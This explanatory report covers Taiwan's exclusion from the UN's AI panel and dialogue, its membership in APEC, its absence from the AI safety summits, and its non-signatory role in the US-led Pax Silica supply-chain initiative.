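# Taiwan's exclusion from multilateral AI governance and its bilateral technology diplomacy

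## Why does Taiwan have no seat in the United Nations' work on AI?

Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, is an island of about 23.5 million people with its own elected government, armed forces and currency. The government that lost the Chinese civil war moved there in 1949. The People's Republic of China, which won, has never ruled the island but regards it as its own territory. Only twelve states, including the Vatican, have diplomatic relations with Taipei, most of them small countries in the Pacific, the Caribbean and Central America. Other governments deal with it through representative offices that serve as unofficial embassies. Taiwan's factories, above all those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

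In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other parties. Taiwan's government has had no seat at the UN since 1971 and has none in this work. It campaigns every year to participate in the UN system. It conducts its technology diplomacy through the few forums that admit it and through direct ties with the United States, Japan and European governments.

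The one-China principle is Beijing's position that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it and that the People's Republic is China's sole legal government. A one-China policy, by contrast, is a third government's own position, which may acknowledge Beijing's claim without endorsing it. Taiwan's supporters abroad usually ask for its "meaningful participation" in international bodies, meaning membership in those that do not require statehood and observer or guest status in those that do.

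### What the 1971 resolution decided

Until October 1971, the government in Taipei held China's seat at the UN, including the permanent place on the Security Council. That month, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which restored the rights of the People's Republic of China, recognised its representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then the leader in Taipei, from the UN and its related organisations. The resolution does not mention Taiwan by name or address who holds sovereignty over the island or whether its people may take part in UN work by some other route.

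Beijing argues that Taiwan is part of China and that the Assembly, by awarding the seat for the whole of China, also settled Taiwan's representation. On this view, giving Taipei a separate place in a UN body would amount to recognising "two Chinas". The conclusion follows if Taiwan is part of China, but that claim is not in the resolution. Beijing bases it mainly on the Allied declarations of 1943 and 1945 on returning the island to China.

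Taipei denies that the 1971 resolution addresses Taiwan's status. It argues that the General Assembly chose between two governments that both claimed to represent China, and that Beijing cannot speak for Taiwan's people because it has never ruled them. When Taipei opened its annual UN campaign on 1 September 2026, it accused China of continuing to misinterpret the resolution to justify Taiwan's exclusion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion* (2026).

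Britain is among the governments that reject Beijing's reading of the resolution but stop well short of Taipei's aims. *UK dodges question on whether it will support Taiwan’s participation* (Alton, 2024) reproduces written answers that the government gave Parliament in December 2024. In them, Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, wrote that the resolution settled only which government represents China in the UN. In her view, it made no "determination over the status of Taiwan" and should not prevent Taiwan's meaningful participation in international bodies. David Alton, the independent peer who put the question, also asked whether Britain had considered side meetings with Taiwanese representatives at UN conventions that exclude them. Chapman replied that the government always considers opportunities to engage with Taiwan in the margins of international events. Alton criticised this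 as a "semi detached policy".

Even if every government adopted the British reading, Taiwan would not get a seat. The UN Charter opens membership only to states, and an applicant needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where the People's Republic has a veto. Britain supports membership for Taiwan only in bodies that do not require statehood. The argument over Resolution 2758 can change only forms of participation short of membership, such as whether an agency may invite Taiwan as an observer or whether a secretariat treats a Taiwanese expert like any other. Most questions about Taiwan's participation in the UN's AI bodies are of this kind.

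### The rules of the Panel and the Dialogue

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for both bodies. The four-page resolution covers only non-military AI and mentions neither Taiwan nor Resolution 2758.

To fill the Panel, the Secretary-General publishes an open call with selection criteria, then draws up a list of 40 names. He weighs expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary outlook, geography and gender, and seeks candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. He must give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". He may not pick more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, or anyone who works for the UN. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. The General Assembly then appoints the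 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity.

A scholar from Taiwan can apply through the open call, because the Assembly set no nationality requirement for it. Her appointment would not give Taiwan a delegation, since members speak only for themselves. The text does not exclude government officials either, as long as they are not UN employees.

The resolution has no clause on the later difficulties a Taiwanese candidate would face, so they have to be inferred. Taipei cannot nominate her because it is not a Member State, though an ally such as Paraguay presumably could. The Assembly did not define nationality. If the UN Secretariat counted her as Chinese, she would compete with every candidate from the People's Republic for two places. The list then goes to the Assembly, where Taipei has no vote. Beijing has a vote but no veto there, but a Secretary-General who wants all forty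 names to pass has an obvious reason to leave out one that would start a fight over China. Informal consultation is probably the easiest way for her to take part, because the Panel may "consult informally with external experts" and the Assembly set no conditions on who those experts are.

The Dialogue is harder for a Taiwanese official to join than for an NGO. The Assembly described it as a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". Taiwan has a government, so one could argue for its presence on that wording alone, but the invitation was narrower. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that helped to coordinate the first Dialogue, announced it in a circular of April 2026, ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026). The circular went to ITU member states and to permanent missions and embassies in Geneva, together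 with the Secretary-General's invitation to heads of state and government. Taiwan is not a member of the ITU and has no permanent mission to the UN. The circular also refers to "Member States" where the Assembly wrote "Governments". It cannot amend the Assembly's resolution, but it is fair evidence of whom the organisers had in mind.

The resolution raises no comparable obstacle for companies, universities and civil society groups. The Assembly did not define "relevant stakeholders" or require them to come from a member state, and it included no clause on registration or identity papers. If organisers turned a Taiwanese group away, they would be following their own practice, not the resolution. The Geneva meeting of 6 and 7 July 2026 drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI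 Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Assembly also encouraged private firms and foundations to help pay for the Panel and the Dialogue, so a Taiwanese chipmaker could in principle help fund the meeting, although Taiwan's government has no right to address it.

Stakeholders can speak at the Dialogue, but only governments negotiate. The next Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must also hold intergovernmental consultations to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. They must consider stakeholders' contributions in doing so. The agreed understandings will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the Panel and the Dialogue come. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether both bodies continue.

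The lack of a delegation would matter most to Taiwan here, but the effect is limited for now. The Panel's yearly report is "non-prescriptive", and each Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Taiwan loses standing and a chance to shape the agenda, but there are no binding duties yet for it to escape or vote on.

### The campaign of September 2026

Taipei is trying to change this through the few governments that recognise it. Under its 2026 slogan, "Chip in with TAIWAN", it complained that 23.5 million people were outside the UN system and pointed to Taiwan's role in semiconductor supply chains. *A table, not a seat* (Huljak, 2026) describes a plan for a joint letter from allied ambassadors, speeches by allies in the General Debate (the yearly round of national addresses to the General Assembly), a ministerial op-ed, side events and publicity in New York, and a cross-party delegation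 of legislators.

Five ambassadors backed the letter sent to the Secretary-General on 18 September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations* (2026). Nine had signed in 2024 and nine in 2025. Huljak treats the fall as a warning sign, not proof of a trend. That caution seems right, because Eswatini, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Tuvalu did not sign the letter but still spoke for Taiwan in the General Debate. Nine allies raised Taiwan in their speeches, by the count of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Guatemala and Haiti did not, and neither did the Vatican, which has only observer status at the UN.

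Paraguay called the exclusion "a stain on the United Nations", and the Marshall Islands warned of the misuse of Resolution 2758 as a pretext for coercion. Palau asked for the reversal of "misinterpretations of rules and procedures". That complaint applies well to the AI bodies, where much depends on how officials interpret texts that don't address Taiwan's participation. Tuvalu asked the UN to facilitate Taiwan's participation in the organisation and in "its specialized agencies and mechanisms", which is broad enough to cover both the Panel and the Dialogue. Nine governments are too few to carry a vote in the 193-member assembly.

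The chip slogan also fails to address Beijing's objection, and more signatures would not change that. The slogan relies on the AI industry's dependence on Taiwanese factories, which nobody in the dispute denies. Beijing's objection is about who may represent the island, so it would stand even if the industry were twice as dependent. The slogan may still persuade governments, which, unlike the UN Secretariat, are free to choose their partners.

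In the same month Taipei also founded the World Alliance for Disaster Management, which President Lai Ching-te described as the first intergovernmental organisation Taiwan had established in 55 years. The alliance deals with earthquakes and other disasters, not AI, but Huljak points out that full membership still depended on diplomatic recognition, even though Taiwan was the host and set the terms. The 13 founding members are Taiwan, 11 of its diplomatic allies and Somaliland, a breakaway region of Somalia. Agencies and other organisations from countries that do not recognise Taiwan joined as observers or partners.

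### APEC, where Taiwan is a member

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) avoids the question of statehood by calling its 21 members "economies". Taiwan is a full member under the name Chinese Taipei, so its officials routinely attend APEC's meetings on AI. Hong Kong is also a separate member. *Results of APEC Digital AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN12)* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists it as "Hong Kong, China" next to the People's Republic.

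APEC issued its first ministerial declaration on digital policy and AI at a meeting in Incheon, South Korea, in August 2025. Yennun Huang, Taiwan's digital minister, led the Taiwanese delegation and spoke for transparency and for involving diverse stakeholders in AI governance. *Minister Yennun Huang Led the Delegation to APEC Digital and AI Ministerial* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes the ministry as one of the declaration's joint issuers.

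Taiwanese officials had spent the previous week in APEC's telecommunications working group, whose programme included a session on the draft ministerial text. Australia proposed merging some of the group's sub-committees, and Russia objected that the necessary rule changes could not be ready in time. The Taiwanese delegation suggested that some sub-committees meet once a year instead of twice. Ordinary membership consists largely of minor discussions like this one, and Taiwan's government cannot take part in them at the UN.

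China chaired APEC in 2026, and the ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July. Deputy Minister Isabel Hou led the Taiwanese delegation this time. Her rank alone is weak evidence of a downgrading by either side, since Japan's communications ministry also sent a vice-minister. According to *MODA Shares Taiwan's Experience and Advocates Deepening of Regional Cooperation* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Hou presented a digital identity wallet that relies on users' consent, subsidies for broadband in remote areas, and computing power the ministry provides to start-ups and small firms. She also described Taiwan's more than 50,000 public government datasets and proposed working with other members to make open data and digital credentials compatible across borders.

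The Chengdu texts are not binding. In the ministerial statement, APEC (2026) acknowledged its members' "different approaches" to AI policy and encouraged them to share knowledge and technology voluntarily, "on mutually acceptable terms". The ministers named data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI as risks, and called on members to promote innovation that addresses these risks. They supported open-source models with strong security assurance. They set no deadlines or numerical targets, and no tests for advanced AI models.

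Hou also attended a separate forum on AI on 24 July. In its statement, APEC (2026) encouraged cooperation on secure development, responsible adoption, conditions for innovation and broad participation. The most concrete commitment was to organise policy dialogues on AI at the plenary meetings of APEC's Digital Economy Steering Group. Taiwan has long worked in that group, so it can expect to join those talks without seeking an invitation.

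The leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026 was more delicate. Taipei normally sends a former official or a business executive to these summits to avoid political trouble, according to Reuters' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026). It chose Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, who had also been its envoy in 2007. Before the summit, Taipei complained repeatedly of Chinese efforts to "belittle" its attendance and demanded written guarantees against them. Beijing replied that it handles the participation of the "Taiwan region" in accordance with the one-China principle and the rules and customs of the relevant APEC memorandums of understanding. Lai insisted that Taiwan was taking part on an equal footing, as AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026) reported. APEC works for Taiwan because its terminology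 lets each government describe Taiwan's participation in its own way, although a Chinese presidency puts that arrangement under more strain than a Korean one.

Before his flight, Shih called Taiwan an indispensable partner in the AI industry and its supply chains. At the summit he argued that human judgment should guide AI, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's APEC Envoy Calls for Human Judgment in AI Development* (2026).

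The leaders' declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook, goes no further than the ministers did. APEC (2026) reaffirmed its "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" in the opening paragraphs. In the innovation section of the Chinese version, published in 川观新闻's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the leaders encouraged members to deal with the malicious use of AI and supported a responsible approach to new technology. They rarely named AI and mostly referred to digital and emerging technologies in general. They also commended the APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030, an earlier leaders' text that presented AI mainly as a source of growth, productivity and resilience. Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) reported a further statement from the same summit, on technology and employment. Taiwan is thus a full member of a forum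 that treats AI mainly as economic policy and asks very little of its members.

China has also proposed an AI institution outside both APEC and the rules of resolution 79/325. Taiwan News reported that Xi Jinping called for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the close of the 2025 APEC summit. Taiwan belongs to APEC, but that membership gives it no claim to a place in the proposed organisation.

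## Did Chinese pressure keep Taiwan out of the AI summits?

The evidence does not show that Beijing demanded Taiwan's exclusion from the AI summits. Hosts that invited only the governments they recognise would have left Taiwan's government out anyway. Reports of Chinese pressure are much more detailed for other conferences, especially RightsCon, a digital rights meeting that Zambia called off in April 2026.

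### Who attended from Taiwan

The AI summits bring together governments, companies and researchers. They have no founding treaty or fixed membership. Each has been hosted by a different country. Taiwan's government does not appear to have signed any of the four declarations, but Taiwanese participants attended at least the last two summits.

| Summit | Taiwan's government | Other Taiwanese participants |
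|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Not on the official attendance list | No Taiwanese organisation on the list |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No known signature | None known |
| Paris, February 2025 | No known signature | Audrey Tang and a delegation of unclear status |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No known signature | Four experts, also serving as panellists |

The record is clearest for the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's official attendance list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 visiting governments, among them China's. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which equals the 27 visitors plus Britain. The European Union also signed. The declaration's full title says it is "by Countries Attending", so an invitation to the summit was in effect also a chance to sign.

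No Taiwanese company, university or institute is on the list either. The chip firms Nvidia, Arm and Samsung attended, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, did not. Its absence is weak evidence of a political decision. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that the organisers limited the summit to about 100 people, partly because the venue was small. They also devoted it to the most advanced AI models, which TSMC does not develop.

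Britain announced the Seoul meeting in advance as a "mini virtual Summit". Its main result was a commitment to create a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The network spans ten countries and the European Union, according to *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (Oweke, 2026). Taiwan is not a member, although it has its own AI evaluation centre. Being outside the network probably harms Taiwan more than not signing the summits' declarations, because the declarations have, in Oweke's judgement, led to little coordinated action, whereas a network of institutes gives the people who test models a reason to stay in contact.

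Audrey Tang, Taiwan's ambassador-at-large for cyber affairs, attended the Paris summit and spoke about Taiwan's experience. Tang later gave the visit as an example of being "summoned by missions of Taiwan around the world", which suggests that Taiwan's representative office in France was involved. Tang did not say whether the French hosts had sent an invitation, or in what capacity. In a bulletin on Taiwan's economy, DG Trésor, the French Treasury's directorate for economic policy, also reported that a Taiwanese delegation was at the summit. It listed this under bilateral relations, next to news of a Taiwanese company buying a French start-up.

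Taiwan's representative in India, Mumin Chen, said openly that four experts had come to New Delhi to attend, serve as panellists and "join all the discussions" (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwanese experts see model for 'sovereign AI' development in India* (2026) identified three Taiwanese experts at the summit: Liu Ching-yi, a professor and vice chair of the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence, Chen Ling-jyh, head of the Taiwan AI Academy, and Hsia Yun, a researcher at the National Institute of Cyber Security. Hsia works on international collaboration at a public institute, so the distinction between expert and official was slight. Hsia and Liu both seem to have wanted more than a place on a panel. Hsia hoped that Taiwan could "participate more deeply in discussions on AI governance", and Liu wanted it to use its strength in chips to gain more of a say.

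### A demand, caution or an ordinary guest list?

There is no public record of Beijing asking Britain to keep Taiwan away from Bletchley. Tang's remarks about Paris and the two reports from New Delhi contain no complaint of Chinese interference. There is too little evidence to reach a conclusion about Seoul. Diplomats usually make such requests in private, so the lack of a record does not rule one out. But Taipei publicly protested the incidents in Zambia and Kenya described below within days, and would probably have done the same over a summit if it had known of a Chinese demand.

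The invitation lists would help to show whether Chinese pressure kept Taiwan out. In November 2023 a member of the British Parliament asked ministers to publish the invitation and attendance lists for Bletchley. Saqib Bhatti, answering for the technology department, pointed only to the list of organisations that had attended, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It therefore remains unclear whether Britain considered inviting anyone from Taiwan, or whether anyone there declined.

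The simplest explanation for the missing government delegation is that the hosts invited states they recognise. None of the four hosts recognises Taiwan, and all 27 visiting governments at Bletchley represent UN members. Hosts following this practice would leave Taiwan out without any pressure from Beijing. This does not explain why Taiwanese companies and universities were also absent from Bletchley. The limit on numbers is a better explanation for that.

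Hosts also chose to invite only recognised states, since no summit charter required it. In November 2024 Alton, the peer who had questioned the government about the UN, asked whether Britain would support Taiwan's participation in future AI summits. In a written answer on 12 December (HL2802), Baroness Chapman repeated Britain's general support for Taiwan's meaningful participation in international forums, but added that attendance at future summits was "a matter for each event's host country". This is correct, since Britain could not issue invitations for France or India, but it also let her avoid committing to lobby them. She did not explain the guest list at Bletchley, which a previous British government had chosen as host. By her reasoning, Switzerland will make the next decision, as it is due to host the 2027 summit.

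A host might also leave Taiwan out to avoid trouble with Beijing before Beijing has asked for anything. Britain had a motive to do this, because it badly wanted China to attend and a Taiwanese delegation could have put that at risk. In a written answer of October 2023, the technology department argued that it could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech" (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023).

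Yet Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for the second day and declined to explain why. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, still attended that day's ministerial meeting but did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. A government prepared to offend China in this way could have invited a Taiwanese expert if it had wanted one. No published document shows British officials considering whether to do so, so the idea that they left Taiwan out through caution remains an inference.

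It is also hard to tell whether officials left Taiwan out from caution or habit. Officials who never think of inviting Taipei may be following a routine that decades of Chinese objections helped to create. If so, Beijing still had influence, even though nobody in London received a demand about the summit. The simplest explanation for Taiwan's lack of a government seat is still that the organisers worked from an ordinary list of recognised states.

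### What happened at RightsCon

Access Now runs RightsCon, the world's largest conference on human rights and technology. It held the 2025 edition in Taipei and planned the next for Lusaka, Zambia, from 5 to 8 May 2026, expecting more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online. The Taiwanese participants at issue came from civil society groups, not the government.

The organisers published their account on 1 May in Access Now's *A statement to our community about why RightsCon 2026 will not take* (2026). The Zambian government had endorsed the event in a press release on 26 April. On 27 April the Ministry of Technology and Science telephoned the organisers to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese participants planned to attend in person. Soon afterwards, immigration officers began telling arriving participants that the conference would not take place.

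On 28 April a senior official at the ministry called to warn that the government would cancel or postpone the event. He "faltered" over where the decision had come from, and asked for the programme and the participant list, both of which the organisers had already supplied. State media announced a postponement at 9:33 that evening. The ministry's first formal letter arrived the next day over WhatsApp. In the passages that Access Now quoted, the ministry wanted more information about the themes and "full alignment with Zambia's national values", but did not mention Taiwan.

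Access Now learned "informally from multiple sources" that the actual conditions for holding the conference were to moderate certain topics and exclude several at-risk groups, including the Taiwanese, from taking part in person or online. It refused, and announced on 29 April that the conference would not go ahead. If Zambia did ask for a ban on online participation, its concern went beyond visas and passports, since joining online requires neither.

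Zambia's public reasons changed over the following weeks. On 28 April Felix Mutati, the technology minister, said that some speakers and participants still needed "administrative and security clearances" (Pongweni, *Zambia cancels world’s largest digital rights conference after pressure from Chinese government*, 2026). The government also wanted the event to fit "diplomatic protocols" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights*, 2026). On 29 April Thabo Kawana, a senior official at the information ministry, emphasised the conference's themes instead.

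A month later, Kawana conceded that "diplomatic sensitivities that emerged shortly before the event" had played a role, Heard (2026) reported in *RightsCon*. He denied that external pressure drove Zambia's decisions and called the country sovereign and non-aligned. His concession is the closest any named Zambian official has come to confirming the organisers' account, although he did not mention China or Taiwan in the remarks Heard quoted.

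Beijing does not appear to have answered this question publicly. The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to questions from Reuters (Satter, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) received no immediate response from the Chinese embassy in Lusaka and could not independently verify that China had a role. Taiwan's foreign ministry, however, blamed Beijing and issued its "strongest condemnation" on 3 May (Taipei Times, 2026).

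Most of the evidence about China comes from people speaking informally. Access Now did not name the officials who called. An activist on the local organising committee told Human Rights Watch that Beijing had expressed displeasure about the Taiwanese guests. NDTV (2026) reported that the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese group, had been warned that its members might have trouble entering Zambia because of possible concerns at the Chinese Embassy. *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires 'Full Alignment' With 'National Values'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Zambian news site whose "well-placed sources" said the government had cancelled the summit because Taiwanese delegates might speak against China in a venue that China had donated. These accounts agree, but they may all come from the same few officials. Nobody has published a Chinese diplomatic note, and no named witness has described the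 demand on the record.

Lingua Sinica's *China’s Long Arm in Lusaka* quotes Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, which follows China's role in developing countries, complaining that human rights groups had blamed China "despite providing no evidence". That goes too far, because a ministry's private explanation to its partner is evidence, even at second hand, and Access Now had little to gain by inventing it while it was still trying to save the event.

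Sishuwa Sishuwa, a Zambian political historian, made a stronger objection, telling Heard that Chinese pressure was an "excuse" and that domestic politics drove the decision. Parliament, next door to the conference centre, was considering at least 70 bills, some of them repressive, and a general election was due in August. Thousands of visiting activists would have been an embarrassment.

The timing suggests that domestic politics was not the whole explanation. The government already knew about the bills and the election when it endorsed RightsCon on 26 April, yet it reversed itself within two days. Domestic politics does help explain why Zambia reportedly wanted control over topics as well as guests. Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision* similarly treats Chinese pressure as the main trigger and Zambia's democratic decline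 as a contributing cause. *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (Li, 2026) also treats the two as intertwined.

RightsCon makes a Chinese demand over an AI summit more believable, because it suggests that Beijing's diplomats will object even to Taiwanese campaigners at a technology conference. It does not show that they objected in London, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi. Zambia was also unusually exposed to Chinese pressure. China is its largest official creditor, with $5.7 billion outstanding, and a Chinese company had agreed a $1.5 billion power investment there in the same month, according to Just Security. The two governments also co-hosted UN meetings on AI capacity-building in 2024, according to Lingua Sinica's database. None of the summit hosts depends on China to this degree. If Beijing did object to Tang in Paris or to the four experts in New Delhi, they took part anyway.

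### The ocean conference in Kenya and the democracy summit in Seoul

Kenya gave a clearer official reason two months later. Taiwan had taken part in the Our Ocean Conference, a yearly marine protection meeting, since 2015, according to IANS's *Taiwan Foreign Ministry slams China for blocking participation in Kenya conference* (2026). In June 2026 Taiwanese scholars travelled to Mombasa for an academic event before the main conference, which Taipei says the Kenyan government had invited them to attend. The organisers refused them badges. Taipei's foreign ministry said Kenyan authorities then took the scholars' passports and phones, detained the scholars for more than 20 hours and deported them. Taiwan withdrew from the conference on 16 June, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan withdraws from ocean conference after Kenya detains delegates* (2026).

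Taipei said Chinese pressure had kept its delegates out of an ocean conference in Kenya. Korir Sing'oei, the top civil servant at Kenya's foreign ministry, replied that his country "recognizes only one China", according to ABC News' *Kenya accused of deporting Taiwanese conference delegates on China's behalf* (2026). He argued that holders of Taiwanese passports lacked proper documents and would not in any case be part of a formal state meeting. Beijing praised Kenya for "resolutely upholding the One China principle", in a statement quoted by The Straits Times' *Taiwan says its delegates have been barred from ocean conference in Kenya* (2026). In the quoted remarks, Beijing neither admitted nor denied asking Kenya to exclude the delegates.

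Sing'oei's reason and Taipei's accusation could both be true, since Kenya may have applied its own policy under Chinese pressure. Its official explanation would be the same with or without that pressure, so outsiders cannot tell which happened. An AI summit host that cited non-recognition would leave the same uncertainty. The conference's rules cannot have been the obstacle in Kenya, because earlier hosts had admitted Taiwan for years. The host had changed, and Chapman also attributed the decision for the AI summits to the host.

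South Korea took a gentler approach in March 2024, when it hosted the Summit for Democracy, an intergovernmental meeting that began as an American initiative. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, contributed a recorded talk as a private individual, so the audience could hear a serving minister without South Korea having to receive one. South Korea seems to have been cautious, but we can't tell from the format alone whether Beijing had complained first. The AI summit, also held in Seoul, opened two months later with no known Taiwanese contribution.

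## What does cooperation with the United States give Taiwan on AI?

Cooperation with the United States gives Taiwan regular talks on AI with American officials and a place at the meetings of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on secure supply chains for AI and chips. The United States also co-hosts workshops where Taiwanese officials meet foreign experts. Almost none of this is binding, and it gives Taiwan no say when the United States discusses AI with China.

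### Talks without diplomatic relations

The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979, when it recognised the People's Republic. Since then, the American Institute in Taiwan has done the work of an embassy in Taipei, and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office has done the same for Taiwan in Washington. These offices sign documents between the two governments, though senior officials can attend. In January 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economy minister, watched the offices sign a joint statement on economic security, according to *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, a client note by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia.

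Taiwan and the United States hold regular economic talks called the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD). The talks began in November 2020, near the end of Donald Trump's first term, and continued under Joe Biden. Taipei Times reported that the round held in the Washington area on 27 January 2026 was the sixth, and the first since Trump returned to office.

Kung's ministry described agreement in seven areas: AI supply chains, digital infrastructure, critical minerals, drones, skilled workers, projects in third countries, and bilateral matters such as investment screening and double taxation. The two sides want closer partnerships in AI and robotics, and will look for ways to work together on trusted AI systems in third countries. They also plan to continue work on reliable collections of traditional Chinese text for training language models. Taiwan writes in traditional characters,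 while most Chinese text online uses the mainland's simplified ones. A model trained mainly on mainland text may well pick up Beijing's vocabulary and its account of Taiwan.

None of this appears to bind either side, and BowerGroupAsia called the outcome "agenda-heavy but deliverable-light". In the joint statement, as quoted in *Lai* by the journalist Lin (2026), Taipei and Washington agreed to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and to deepen economic cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". Many items on the ministry's list are topics to explore or exchange views on.

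President Lai Ching-te was more enthusiastic. In the Presidential Office's *President Lai meets Semiconductor Industry Association delegation* (2026), he calls the joint statement a milestone that put cooperation on a "more institutionalized and strategic foundation". The best evidence for this is the working groups the two sides were setting up, which give officials a reason to meet between the yearly rounds. But regular meetings don't guarantee results. Double taxation is still on the agenda, although the American chip industry has publicly asked both governments to deal with it. The usual remedy is a tax treaty, which Washington cannot easily sign with a government it does not recognise.

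BowerGroupAsia also saw the January round as more about security than trade. It compared the agenda with the US National Security Strategy of December 2025, which prioritized deterring a conflict over Taiwan and linked this to the island's chip industry. Low-orbit satellites, protected undersea cables and drones made without Chinese parts would all help Taiwan function under a blockade or attack. On this reading, which seems sound, AI is one part of a plan to make Taiwan harder to coerce.

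Ministers also travel to Washington outside the EPPD. Taiwan's digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, discussed cooperation on AI and cybersecurity with American officials, think tanks and large technology companies during a visit in September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026).

### Taiwan's place in Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the entire AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Governments join by signing a non-binding declaration. The Lithuanian government has published what appears to be its text, in which the signatories support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors" and want to reduce "excessive dependencies". They do not name China, though American worries about Chinese control of rare earths were a main reason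 for the initiative.

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain signed at the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December. Taiwan did not, even though it makes most of the chips in question. The State Department had left it off the list of participants published the day before, then named it in a fact sheet as having made "guest contributions", along with the European Union, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Helberg denied that Taiwan had been sidelined, telling reporters that it had accepted an American invitation and was "at the table", according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025).

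Helberg's main explanation was that Washington did not want to duplicate its EPPD talks with Taipei. This is not very convincing, because a bilateral channel was evidently no obstacle for Japan. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan signed a separate joint statement with the United States just before the summit and then signed the declaration as well.

He also asked for "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold" with Taipei, and later in December said that signing would depend on "a mutual coming of the minds on the text of the declaration". He did not say which words were the problem. It may have been the language of statehood, since the signatories in the Lithuanian copy speak of making "our nations stronger". Beijing would certainly object to Taiwan signing under that phrase, but it is a guess that Washington or Taipei held back for this reason.

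The January 2026 joint statement let Taiwan support the declaration without signing it. Helberg called this a "major milestone" and gave no date for full entry. BowerGroupAsia concluded that Taiwan's status was "part of the design", because it brought Taiwan into the trusted group without the political and legal steps of formal accession. This explanation fits the facts better than Helberg's point about duplication.

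The European Union and Germany signed during the week of the second summit, held on 25 and 26 June. This brought the total to 24 signatories, according to Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026). The EU had been a guest alongside Taiwan in December, as had Canada, which still had not signed. Isabel Hou, the deputy digital minister, represented Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant", Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reported.

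Taiwan's foreign ministry promised to keep building secure supply chains with the United States and other partners, hoping to widen Taiwan's "international space", its usual term for room to act abroad, according to CNA's *台灣出席矽盛世峰會 外交部：強化高科技供應鏈合作* (2026).

At the same summit, more than 30 governments endorsed a joint statement on AI policy that favours growth, innovation and light regulation. Taiwan Sun did not name Taiwan among the signatories, but its list was incomplete.

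In early November 2026, the State Department's website listed 25 signatories and still had Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant", according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). On 15 November, ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat". The ten were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that they proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. They imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

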